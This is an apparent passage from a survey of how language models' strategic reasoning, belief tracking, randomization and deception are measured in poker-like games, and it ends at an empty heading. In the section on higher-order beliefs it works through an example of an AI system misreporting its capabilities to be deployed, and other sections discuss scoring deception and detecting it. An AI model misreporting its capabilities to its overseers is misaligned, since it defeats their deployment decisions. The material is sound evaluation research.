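When players talk, testers often classify what they say. *Four Bridges* (2026) does this for a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly. Its rules first record how much the agent disclosed, from nothing to naming the deadly room. They then record deceptive acts, such as suggesting that a particular agent enter the deadly room, calling a safe room deadly, or publicly volunteering for the deadly room while choosing another. A suggestion that someone enter the deadly room still counts as deceptive if the agent gives a warning before or after it. These rules are easy to apply consistently, but they do not measure whether anyone believed the agent.

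Counting false statements misses a lot of deception. Starace and colleagues describe a game character that was built to mislead players and used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, mostly through true statements and selective framing. Silence can also mislead if the other player expects a warning. Deception can also consist simply of concealment, which is the main task in The Chameleon, a party game where all but one of the players know a secret word.

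Deception can also be measured by its effect on the listener's beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several scores for language model conversations with human ratings of how deceptive each conversation was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment, which measures how far the listener's belief ends up from the truth, agreed best with the ratings. It did better than counting falsehoods or using a score that starts from the listener's earlier beliefs, which may already have been wrong. However, belief misalignment can also be high when a listener misunderstands an honest speaker.

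Some studies measure deception by its consequences. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the hidden-role game Among Us, treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes, and measures its effect on outcomes. Votes matter in this game, but players can also vote wrongly for reasons unrelated to the deceiver.

None of these measures establishes intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without reference to intent, as signals that lead others to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. This makes deception easier to test, but it can count a mistake that happens to benefit the system as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that the problem is hard to avoid because whether a falsehood is strategic or a reflex depends on what the model believes. The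 paper takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior. On that view, one false sentence is weak evidence of deception, and a tester needs to see how the system's behavior changes when the facts or incentives change.

### Beliefs and predictions

The most direct way to test anticipation is to ask a player what it believes. Kingston and colleagues ask for a model's belief about the hidden state at every decision, in a separate request after the one for its move. They then compute the total variation distance between this stated belief and the posterior, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. If a first player with the queen faces a bet and says that the jack and the king are equally likely, the distance is

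½ × (|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/2 − 3/4|) = 1/4.

The player has misplaced a quarter of the probability. Kingston and colleagues avoid the more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence because it becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows, as their models' stated beliefs sometimes did.

Two players' beliefs can be equally far from the posterior but wrong in opposite directions. When the posterior probability of the king is 3/4, a player who is certain of the king and a player who thinks both cards are equally likely are each off by 1/4. The first should fold the queen, but the second should call, because with equally likely cards calling averages 0 and folding loses a chip.

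The score also depends on the assumed opponent. A bet from someone who bets every hand carries no information, so the 50–50 belief would be correct. Kingston and colleagues compute the posterior for an equilibrium opponent, whoever the model is playing. A model that reads a weak opponent correctly can therefore appear wrong.

A player can hold an accurate belief and still not use it. The *belief–action gap* is how far a model's action falls short of the best response to its own belief. Kingston and colleagues measure a version of this gap by checking whether the model's move is a best response to the belief it states. A model that fails this check may have ignored its stated belief, or it may have acted on a different one that it never stated. A model can also pass by chance, because a player who picks randomly between two moves finds the better one half the time.

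Testers can also ask a model to predict its opponent's next move, then check the prediction as soon as the opponent plays. The percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how predictable the opponent is. Against an opponent who bets 90% of the time, always predicting a bet is right 90% of the time. An equilibrium second player bets two thirds of the time when the first player has checked a queen, so even a perfect reasoner cannot predict more than two thirds of those moves. Asking for probabilities instead of a single move solves part of this problem. Good predictions also don't guarantee good moves. Kingston and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 predicted an opponent's alternating pattern but failed to act on it.

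### Levels of reasoning

Other researchers measure how many steps of "I think that you think" reasoning a player's choices imply. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses without considering anyone else, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses a game in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two thirds of the average wins. If level 0 players choose at random and average 50, and players at each higher level choose two thirds of the previous level's number, then a level k player chooses 50 × (2/3)^k. This is about 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 15 at level 3. In earlier human data, 168 students averaged 34.7 (level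 0.9) and 130 experts averaged 21.7 (level 2.1).

Converting a player's choice into a level can mislead. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 never loses. A player who notices this can choose 0 without thinking about the opponent, yet the formula assigns that choice an infinite level. In the human data, 38% of the experts and 12% of the students chose 0. A model's level also depends on the prompt and agent design. Across these setups, the average level of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model, differed from the human average by 0.02 to 1.26 levels.

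Deeper reasoning also does not necessarily bring a player closer to equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player always checks at the start. A level-0 second player bets half the time with any card, so a level-1 first player always calls with the queen. A level-2 second player sees that bluffs will fail and never bluffs. A level-3 first player then folds every queen, and a level-4 second player bluffs with every jack. At level 5, the first player goes back to always calling with the queen. The strategies keep repeating this cycle and never reach the equilibrium bluffing rate of one third.

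In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use a more flexible model, in which a level-k player expects to face a mix of players from all lower levels. They assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, their measure of reasoning depth. The probability that a level-k player picks an action is proportional to exp(γkU), where U is the action's expected payoff and γ measures how consistently the player picks better actions. They estimate τ and γ together from 30 choices per game, so that erratic choices are less likely to be mistaken for shallow reasoning.

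The estimated depth of reasoning varies greatly from game to game. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.74 in one competitive game and 0.14 in a game that mixes cooperation and conflict. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in that competitive game but 3.55 in a cooperative one. The scores are better measures of a model's choices in particular games than of a general ability. Some games can't be used to measure depth at all. In ordinary matching pennies, players at every level choose each side half the time, so a deep reasoner's choices look the same as coin flips.

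### Why infinite belief hierarchies fit real players badly

A player who bluffs with the jack has to estimate the probability that the opponent assigns to the jack. This estimate is a *second-order belief*, a belief about another player's belief. Beliefs about beliefs can continue endlessly, a regress that Harsanyi avoided by assuming that all players start with the same probabilities.

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop that assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. They draw games as influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows show which nodes affect or inform others. Each player has its own diagram of the game, which may be wrong, and another of what the other player believes.

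In their example, a human is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The system's capabilities are high with probability 10% and low otherwise. The human can see which they are, and wants to deploy the system only if it reports them truthfully. The system wants to be deployed. It wrongly believes the human can't see its capabilities and will reject a highly capable system, and it assumes the human understands the situation in the same way. We expect the system to report low capabilities every time, and the human to reject it whenever that report is false.

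A Nash equilibrium of the infinite hierarchy does not guarantee this reasoning. The human knows that the system's picture of the game is false and assigns that picture zero probability. Any human policy within it, even random behavior, is therefore a best response. The system would then be responding to a human who is acting irrationally by the system's own understanding of the game. Harsanyi's common-prior assumption can't help, because no common prior could produce these beliefs. Adding more levels therefore doesn't determine what the players will do, and real players probably don't track that many.

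Foxabbott and colleagues instead stop the hierarchy at a finite depth and work upward:

1. At the deepest level, the system thinks the human expects a truthful report. The human's best response would be to deploy the system if it reports low capabilities.
2. The system's best response to that is to report low capabilities every time.
3. The real human anticipates this, checks the actual capabilities, and deploys the system only if the report is true.

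This method gives each player a reason for its choice, but the result depends on what the modeler assumes at the deepest level, just as the levels in the guessing game depend on the starting value of 50. The paper is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show how many levels people or language models use.

### What an action reveals later

Anticipation also includes choosing a move for the information it will bring. Consider again the first player who holds the queen and faces a bet. Without more information, both calling and folding lose one chip on average. If the player could see the opponent's card, they would call against the jack and fold against the king, for an average of

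1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−1) = −1/4.

Seeing the card is therefore worth 3/4 of a chip. Players cannot buy this information in Kuhn poker, but in Dark Hex, a board game where players cannot see each other's stones, they can use a move to find out whether a cell is occupied. Kingston and colleagues score eight properties, including value of information, which they can measure only in Dark Hex.

A move can also increase later earnings by changing what the opponent expects. In another game by Ahmadi and colleagues, one of the player's two moves always earns more immediately. When the largest payoff is set to 10, always making that move earns 1 point per round. Alternating it with the other move, which earns nothing itself, brings in 10 points every second round, or 5 per round on average, because the opponent keeps preparing for the wrong move. But the player would also earn almost 5 by openly committing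 to a random mix that uses the better move slightly less than half the time. A tester might call the alternation deception, although nearly all of the gain comes from planning ahead.

### What each measure can show

A high bluffing rate may result from random betting. In Kuhn poker, a player who bets at random will bet half of its jacks, which is more than the equilibrium rate of one third. It will also bet half of its queens, which a competent player never does, so testers need to compare betting rates across cards. A false statement may also come from a model that misread its card or lost track of the game. Asking the model privately what it holds can help identify these mistakes, and a plan recorded before it speaks can show that it intended to lie.

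Wins are an unreliable measure over short matches. In Kuhn poker, if both players follow equilibrium strategies and the first player always checks at the start, the second player gains an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Single hands swing by so much more than this that the second player is still behind after 100 hands about 30% of the time. The expected advantage equals the 95% margin of error only after about 1,700 hands.

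| Measure | What testers record | What counts as success | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing rate | How often the player bets weak hands | A rate close to equilibrium, with few pointless bets | Random betting also produces bluffs, and the right rate depends on the seat and bet size |
| False statements | Claims that contradict the speaker's private information | For a deceiver, a false claim that others believe | The speaker may have misread the game, and true statements can also deceive |
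| Belief misalignment | Distance between the listener's belief and the truth | For a deceiver, a large distance | The listener may have misunderstood an honest message |
| Deception bonus | Best possible payoff minus that of the best announced mix | A player's gain close to the bonus | It applies to one opponent's way of learning, and is hard to compute in large games |
| Wins or votes | Results of whole games | More wins than a comparable player | Luck and weak opponents can produce wins |
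| Belief error | Distance between the player's belief and the posterior | A distance near zero | The posterior may assume the wrong opponent, and opposite errors can score the same |
| Prediction accuracy | Share of the opponent's moves predicted correctly | Better than always naming the most common move | Nobody can fully predict a player who randomizes |
| Belief–action gap | The move and the best response to the player's belief | No shortfall, or agreement above chance | The player may be acting on a belief it did not state |
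| Reasoning depth | The level, or τ, that best explains the choices | Enough depth to respond well to the actual opponent | A move that is always best requires no depth, and mixed play can hide it |
| Value of information | Whether the player pays to learn something hidden | Paying only when the information is worth more than it costs | The player may make the revealing move by habit |

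## Small games scored against a computed solution

When a game is small enough to solve, researchers can compare every move and stated belief with a computed answer. Kingston and colleagues did this in November 2026 for more than a million decisions by three language models. Those models are small and date from 2024, but newer studies test some of the same abilities in much stronger models.

### Five games and eight properties

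The three models are Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. None of them reasons at length before it answers. They played five two-player zero-sum games:

- Kuhn poker, with 12 information sets.
- Leduc poker, with 936. It has two cards of each of three ranks, two betting rounds and one shared card.
- Goofspiel with four cards each, with 162. Both players secretly choose a card to bid for each prize.
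- Liar's Dice with one die each, with 24,576. Players see only their own die and make rising claims about both until someone challenges.
- Dark Hex on a two-by-two board, with 134.

Each model faced four opponents. One always bet, one followed the CFR+ equilibrium, one was a fixed program that had learned by playing against itself, and one computed a posterior and played the best response to it. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the last opponent used only a fixed fallback policy. Each model played 10,000 hands without memory against each opponent in each game.

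The study scores eight properties and measures one of them, belief, in two ways. The results below are for play without memory at temperature 0, except those for adaptivity.

| Property | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | How far the policy shifts when the actions get new names | Up to 0.38 in total variation distance, outside Dark Hex |
| Adaptivity | Whether play gets closer to the best response over many hands | No clear change in any of 30 cases with memory |
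| Randomization | How much value each move gives up, compared with random play | Clearly better than random in 37 of 60 cases, clearly worse in 9 |
| Payoff sensitivity | How far the policy shifts when testers rescale all payoffs, which should change nothing | 0.02 to 0.12 on average, depending on the model |
| Calibration | Error of the stated probabilities, compared with always stating equal odds | Better than equal odds in 30 of 41 cases |
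| Sequential rationality | Distance from the equilibrium policy in positions that equilibrium play almost never reaches | Closer than random play in three of nine cases, farther in three, unclear in three |
| Belief: error | Distance between the stated belief and the posterior | 0.250 to 0.288 |
| Belief: consistency with action | How often the move is a best response to the stated belief | 39% to 53%, against 36% to 38% by chance |
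| Value of information | Whether the player captures useful information in Dark Hex | 0.43 for Mistral, against at most 0.41 for random play |

A model can score well by repeating one move regardless of the situation. Rescaling the payoffs in Kuhn poker did not change OLMo's policy, because OLMo made the same move whatever its card. Qwen got a perfect score for value of information by repeating a move that happened to reveal something.

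### One decision worked by hand

One example is the second player's decision in Kuhn poker when they hold the jack and the first player has checked. Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria, and any of them could be the reference. In one, the first player opens with a bet one-sixth of the time when holding a jack and half the time when holding a king.

1. The first player checks every queen but only half of the kings, so the posterior is 2/3 for the queen and 1/3 for the king.
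2. If the model says that both cards are equally likely, its belief error is 1/6.
3. In this equilibrium, the first player calls a bluff with half of the queens and all of the kings. A bluff therefore earns −1/2 on average against the queen and −2 against the king. By the model's own belief, that averages −1.25, while checking loses one chip. The best response to the stated belief is to check.
4. If the model bluffs, its move is inconsistent with its belief.
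5. By the true posterior, bluffing also averages −1, so neither move gives up any value.

The last step shows a weakness in the randomization score. The score penalizes only moves that lower the expected payoff, so a model that always picks the same move from an equilibrium mix loses no points for failing to randomize.

The belief score depends on which equilibrium the solver finds. In the equilibrium where the first player never opens with a bet, a belief of equal odds has an error of 0. In the one where the first player bets every king, a check proves that the card is the queen, and the same belief has an error of 1/2. The three models' average belief errors in Kuhn poker were between 0.18 and 0.23, so the choice of equilibrium could matter a good deal.

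When play is scored against an equilibrium, a correct belief about a weak opponent can count as an error, and so can a move that exploits that opponent.

### Stated beliefs and moves

Averaged over all the games, Qwen's stated beliefs were 0.250 from the posterior, OLMo's were 0.283 and Mistral's were 0.288. A player who always stated equal odds would be about 0.35 away, and one who never updated would be 0.17 to 0.18 away, closer than any of the models were.

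The comparison gives this never-updating player the correct belief at its first decision of each hand, so it starts with better beliefs than the models. At later decisions, when the opponent's moves should have changed that belief, its error rises to between 0.42 and 0.49, while the models' errors are 0.42 to 0.43. The models therefore do about as well at these later decisions as a player that has ignored everything since its first decision.

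Some of the errors are elementary. If a Leduc player holds one of the two cards of a rank and the other lies face up, the opponent cannot hold that rank. The prompt explained this, but the models sometimes still gave the rank a positive probability. This error accounts for nearly all of the 5% to 10% of Leduc decisions in which the stated belief and the posterior differed on which cards were possible.

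A model's moves can be consistent with its belief even if the belief is wrong. But a model that always makes the same move will sometimes agree with its belief by coincidence, so Kingston and colleagues also measured agreement in just the match-ups where a model's moves varied with the situation at most decisions. In those match-ups, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo. Liar's Dice is the most demanding test, because a player can have up to 12 legal moves and a random one is rarely a best response. In that game, Qwen's moves matched its stated beliefs 44% of the time, compared with 14% by chance, and OLMo's matched 9%, compared with 13% by chance.

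This doesn't prove that the models ignore their own beliefs. The belief prompt describes the opponent as unexploitable, while the move prompt doesn't describe the opponent at all, so a model might reasonably assume a different opponent in each. The belief prompt also lays out the update in three steps, so the belief score partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

The models may also act on better beliefs than they state. If so, their moves should fit the posterior better than the stated beliefs, but they fit both about equally well. Other researchers look for unstated beliefs by decoding them from a model's activations.

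### Play that ignores the situation

Kingston and colleagues call a decision *state-blind* if the model makes the same move whenever it plays from that seat with the same legal moves, whatever the situation. They could test this in 46 combinations of model, game and opponent, where the model faced enough different situations. In eight of them, the equilibrium policy's most likely move was also constant, which leaves 38 in which a good player would vary its moves. In 10 of these, all of the model's decisions were state-blind, in eight none were, and in the other 20 some but not all were.

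Nine of the 10 fully state-blind cases are in poker. OLMo played this way against all four opponents in Kuhn poker and against one in Leduc, and Mistral did so against all four in Leduc. The tenth case is Qwen in Goofspiel. Qwen was never state-blind in Kuhn poker. When the researchers reversed the order of the moves in the prompt, Mistral kept choosing the same action in Leduc, so it was not simply picking the first one listed.

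A model that ignores its cards can still look competent. The researchers also measured how often each model's move came within 0.01 of the best available value against equilibrium play. In Leduc, Mistral, which ignored its cards, and Qwen, which mostly used them, both scored 88%. In Kuhn poker, OLMo scored 83% and Qwen 78%. Many moves are equally good against an equilibrium opponent, who does nothing to exploit a player who ignores the cards.

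### What memory and temperature change

The researchers also gave the models a record of earlier hands, either a running summary or the summary plus a transcript of recent hands. They then measured the share of decisions at which the model always made the same move when it had the same options. This share fell in nine of the 13 combinations of model and game where it could have fallen. Some drops with the transcript were large: from 90% to 0% for Qwen in Dark Hex, from 100% to 17% for Mistral in Leduc, and from 100% to 29% for OLMo in Kuhn poker.

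Play was more varied with the transcript, but not necessarily better. All three models' stated beliefs moved farther from the posterior, with Qwen's distance rising from 0.25 to 0.30. The longer prompt may simply have disrupted a fixed habit. Testing that would have required adding irrelevant text of the same length, which the researchers did not do.

The study found no clear evidence that the models learned to exploit their opponents, but its test, which compares the first thousand hands with the second thousand, could hardly have detected such learning. A program designed to adapt raised its winnings against the always-betting opponent in Kuhn poker from 0.14 chips per hand in the first hundred hands to 0.34 afterward. Nearly all of this improvement came early in the first thousand hands, so the program's adaptivity score was also close to zero.

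The researchers then repeated the experiment at temperature 0.2, which adds a little randomness to the replies:

| Measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief error: Qwen, OLMo, Mistral | 0.250, 0.283, 0.288 | 0.252, 0.298, 0.284 |
| Moves consistent with the stated belief: Qwen, OLMo, Mistral | 53%, 39%, 43% | 54%, 43%, 40% |
| Fully state-blind match-ups | 16 of 46 | 5 of 50 |
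| State-blind decisions, OLMo in Kuhn poker | 100% | 0% |
| Combinations in which memory made play more varied | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The findings about beliefs hold at both temperatures, but those about state-blind play depend heavily on which temperature is used. OLMo's drop from 100% to 0% doesn't show that its play began to depend on its cards, because random variation in its replies can also break up a constant pattern.

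### Choosing to randomize and carrying it out

The randomization score has this weakness, so a failure to mix has to be tested separately. Yang's 2025 horse-racing game, described earlier, offers the model a random draw, so difficulty producing random choices cannot explain refusing the draw. The stronger models accepted it more often when the prompt identified random play as the equilibrium.

Against weaker opponents, even the strong models stopped randomizing and exploited the opponents' patterns. This is sensible, but it would fail a test that rewards only equilibrium play. Both players in this game have the same information and see every past race, so only the opponent's next choice is hidden.

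*Do Language Models Mix?*, from November 2026, tests six recent models with a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies. The players choose at the same time and only once. With the largest prize, the payoffs are:

| | Column player picks Left | Column player picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player picks Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row player picks Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

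In equilibrium, the row player still picks Top only half the time, despite the temptation of the $80 prize, because this leaves the column player indifferent between Left and Right. The large prize changes only the column player's mix, which drops to Left one time in eight. The row player earns $18.75 on average in equilibrium, but only $10 by always picking Top against an opponent who expects it and picks Right.

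When they reasoned before answering, all six models, as row players, chose Top, the row with the large prize, too often. They picked it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of people who did so in a 2001 experiment with payoffs in the same proportions. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5). None of the six was its developer's strongest model.

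Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 computed the equilibrium mix in their written reasoning and then argued for a single move. They did this in every reply in a random sample, 16 from Gemma 4 and 12 from Qwen3.8. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and picked Top.

When all the prizes were balanced and the correct mix was 50–50, the models playing as row player chose whichever move the prompt listed first in nearly every reply. Their overall frequencies matched the correct mix only because the researcher had listed each move first in half of the prompts. Pooled frequencies can therefore match the solution even when play is completely predictable.

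In a separate task, the prompt told the model what probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned nearly always chose the more likely option. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. When shown their earlier choices, some models kept their totals close to the target instead of making each choice at random. Told to choose one option a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from random draws.

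A random number generator almost completely solved this second problem. All six models used it in nearly every decision of the probability task, and their errors fell to about what chance alone would produce. In the game, however, they could choose whether to use it. Haiku nearly always used it and Luna usually did, and an opponent could no longer reliably exploit their habits. When the prize was larger than in the balanced game, Gemma 4 used the generator in only 7% of decisions. An opponent who knew the habits of Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Gemini or Nemotron could still earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

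Jang and colleagues found that assistant training makes models worse at sampling, and this seems to carry over to games. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that assistant training generally makes models easier to exploit in games that require randomizing between moves.

### Large reasoning models

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on program-generated card games. The games resemble poker but have new rules, so no model could have memorized their solutions. The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium.

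Five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. In 24 of the solved games, the researchers also computed how many chips each move gave up against equilibrium play. GPT-6 Astra, which played in September 2026, gave up nothing in 99.1% of its decisions. The weakest models did so in 89% of decisions in the easiest third of the games and 69% in the hardest. The researchers could score only two of the 16 hardest games this way, because most are too large to solve.

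By this standard, the best model now makes almost no errors that lower its expected payoff in solved games. But like the randomization score, this measure can miss a failure to mix, because a player who never mixes can still lose no expected payoff. To test for mixing directly, each model received the same prompt ten times at the information sets where the equilibrium mixes. No model mixed as the equilibrium does. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these information sets. After a correction for the small number of replies, its answers were 0.19 from the equilibrium mix in total variation distance, compared with 0.22 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. GPT-5.4 came closest, at 0.07, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

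In these games, an opponent who exploited this predictability perfectly would gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. These figures exclude gains from a model's other mistakes, because the calculation sets all its other decisions to equilibrium play.

In one generated game, a model's results also depended on what it expected of its opponent. The game has three cards, and both players know who holds the queen. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player always bets the king and bluffs with the jack with probability 9/13. In the tournament, though, few players bluffed. GPT-5.4 folded the queen to bets, which was right against such opponents. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama, which always called with the queen. DeepSeek-V3.1 also always called, reasoning that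 after a bet the jack and the king were equally likely. Like the small models, it changed its beliefs too little in response to the opponent's moves.

Strong models can choose a good response when they know the opponent's policy. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play five solved games against programs whose complete policies were either included in the prompt or hidden. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. With the policies in the prompt, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1, within sampling error. With the policies hidden, they scored 0.81 and 0.71, respectively. Llama scored 0.53 in both conditions. The stronger models therefore seem to struggle mainly with inferring the policy, which they had little chance to do in single deals without memory.

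A model asked for probabilities instead of moves doesn't need to randomize, but in larger games the probabilities it gives are often wrong too. Wang and colleagues tested eight configurations of models up to GPT-5.5 in August 2026. In a version of Liar's Dice with two three-sided dice per player, the models' probabilities for each move were off by an average of 17 percentage points. The models also misjudged frequencies in Texas hold'em, where GPT-5.5 did no better with high reasoning effort than with low.

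*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 had a similar weakness in Flop Hold'em, a reduced form of poker with about a billion information sets. Across 20,000 of these, GPT-5.5's stated probabilities had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.75 from those of a program trained to approximate an equilibrium. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that program's policy averaged 0.002. The divergence is large when a model gives almost no probability to a move the program often makes, so a few overconfident answers could account for much of GPT-5.5's average.

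These studies of large models score moves and move probabilities but do not elicit the models' beliefs about the hidden cards at each decision. Kingston and colleagues are now extending their belief tests to models of about 30 billion parameters, including reasoning models, in games with longer sequences of moves.

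## Full-scale poker and tournaments between models

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game in which Libratus beat four professionals in 2017, is the standard test of poker at full scale. Each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up, three on the *flop*, one on the *turn* and one on the *river*. The players bet before the flop and after each of these stages, and can bet any amount up to their whole stack. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the shared five wins the pot. Before each deal, one player posts a small blind and the other a big blind twice as large, and they switch every hand.

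Measuring a language model's exploitability in this game would require collecting its replies in far too many situations, so researchers instead look at how much it wins against a strong program or other models.

### Luck and how AIVAT removes it

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. After adjusting for luck, they estimated that GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 bb/100. Its unadjusted result was a win of 29 bb/100, far above the roughly 5 bb/100 that strong professionals win.

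They made the adjustment with AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), a method from Burch, Schmid and colleagues' *AIVAT* (2016) that corrects for the cards. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player's expected result at equilibrium is −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, for an average of −1/18. The king is worth 7/6 + 1/18 = 11/9 chips more than an average card, so if the first player wins two chips with a king, AIVAT subtracts 11/9 and records a win of 7/9. It adds 17/18 after a jack and 5/18 after a queen.

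These corrections cancel out over many deals, so they remove noise without favoring either player. This holds even if the card values are wrong, because each correction is the value of the card dealt minus the average value of all the cards that could have been dealt. Nobody knows the exact values in hold'em, and poor estimates remove less of the luck.

AIVAT can do more when one player is a program with a known policy. It corrects for the program's random choices in the same way as for the cards. It also replaces the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands on which the program might have made the same moves. The model could not see the program's cards, so it would have played the same way against any of them. For GPT-5.4, the adjustments add up as follows:

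| | GPT-5.4's result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| Chips actually won | +29.1 |
| After averaging over the program's possible hands | +5.5 |
| After also removing the luck of the cards | −4.1 |
| After also removing the luck of the program's choices | −17.8 |

Burch and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased and found that it cut the standard deviation to a third, so a test needs only about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found nearly the same reduction, 68%, over a million games in which a program played itself. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), researchers also used this family of methods to evaluate DeepStack and Pluribus against human players.

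### Playing a near-equilibrium program

In 2022, a program from GTO Wizard, a company that offers tools for studying poker, beat Slumbot, the last champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. In the benchmark, each language model played 5,000 hands against this program. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The models had no calculators or other tools. The prompt said that the opponent was trying to approximate a Nash equilibrium.

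| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always folding | −64.6 | 1.7 |
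| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Random moves | −284.9 | 15.1 |

A player who always folds can lose at most 75 bb/100, because they post half a big blind in one hand and a whole one in the next. The actual loss is smaller because the program sometimes folds first. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as such a player would, so it would have done much better by folding every hand. Grok 4 did about as well as a player who always folds.

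OpenAI's models cut their losses from 136.2 bb/100 to 16 in less than three years. Reasoning accounts for much of the difference, since GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much without it. But with extra-high reasoning, GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands took 636 hours of running time and cost $1,915. Even with AIVAT, the top four results are too close together to rank the models.

*PokerSkill* (May 2026) reports newer results against the same program. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 ± 2.8. The paper's method for improving play reduced GPT-5.5's loss to 5.7. Even with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost less than Slumbot had, although the two ranges overlap slightly. Both studies predate GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4.

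### Misread cards and revealing raises

Some of the losses come from misreading cards. GPT-5.3 had the best score, but in about 2% of hands it mistook cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse. Two cards of the same suit are worth more because they can more easily become a flush. When GPT-5.3 held the ace of hearts and the six of spades, it raised partly because of the hand's "strong suited playability". These mistakes usually happened before the flop, and the model then played the rest of the hand based on the misreading. Provost and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake in every language model they tested. GPT-4 made worse mistakes, such as reading a two, a six and three fives among the shared cards as five fives.

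Other losses came from strategy. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best hands and called with almost all the others. An observant opponent could therefore fold anything but a very strong hand to a re-raise. GPT-5.3 made the same error as a second player in Kuhn poker who bets kings but never bluffs with jacks.

Provost and colleagues also compared charts of how the models and the program play each possible starting hand, and found that the models mixed between actions much less. They conclude that the models look for the best action with the hand they hold, without considering all the hands they could have in that position. The charts are good evidence that the models play predictably, but there is less evidence about what the models considered, because the prompt asked them to explain each move in only one or two sentences.

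### EV mistakes and frequency mistakes

Poker players distinguish two kinds of error. An *EV (expected value) mistake* is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses value against a perfect opponent. In Kuhn poker, opening with a bet on the queen is an EV mistake because it loses half a chip on average, while checking loses a third of a chip.

A *frequency mistake* is choosing an action from the equilibrium mix too often or too rarely. Never bluffing with the jack in the second seat is an example. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed habit is a frequency mistake. A player who always picks rock still breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, but loses every round to one who notices.

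An opponent who always plays the same equilibrium policy punishes only mistakes that lose expected value, as in Kuhn poker. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so Provost and colleagues say their benchmark measures only these mistakes.

GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 is therefore an estimate of the least that a perfect opponent could win from it, because such an opponent could copy GTO Wizard AI. It could probably win more by exploiting the revealing re-raises, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much more. In the small generated games described earlier, even a perfect opponent would have gained very little from GPT-6 Astra's predictability, but hold'em has larger stacks and more rounds of betting, so a predictable player could lose more there.

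### Kaggle Game Arena

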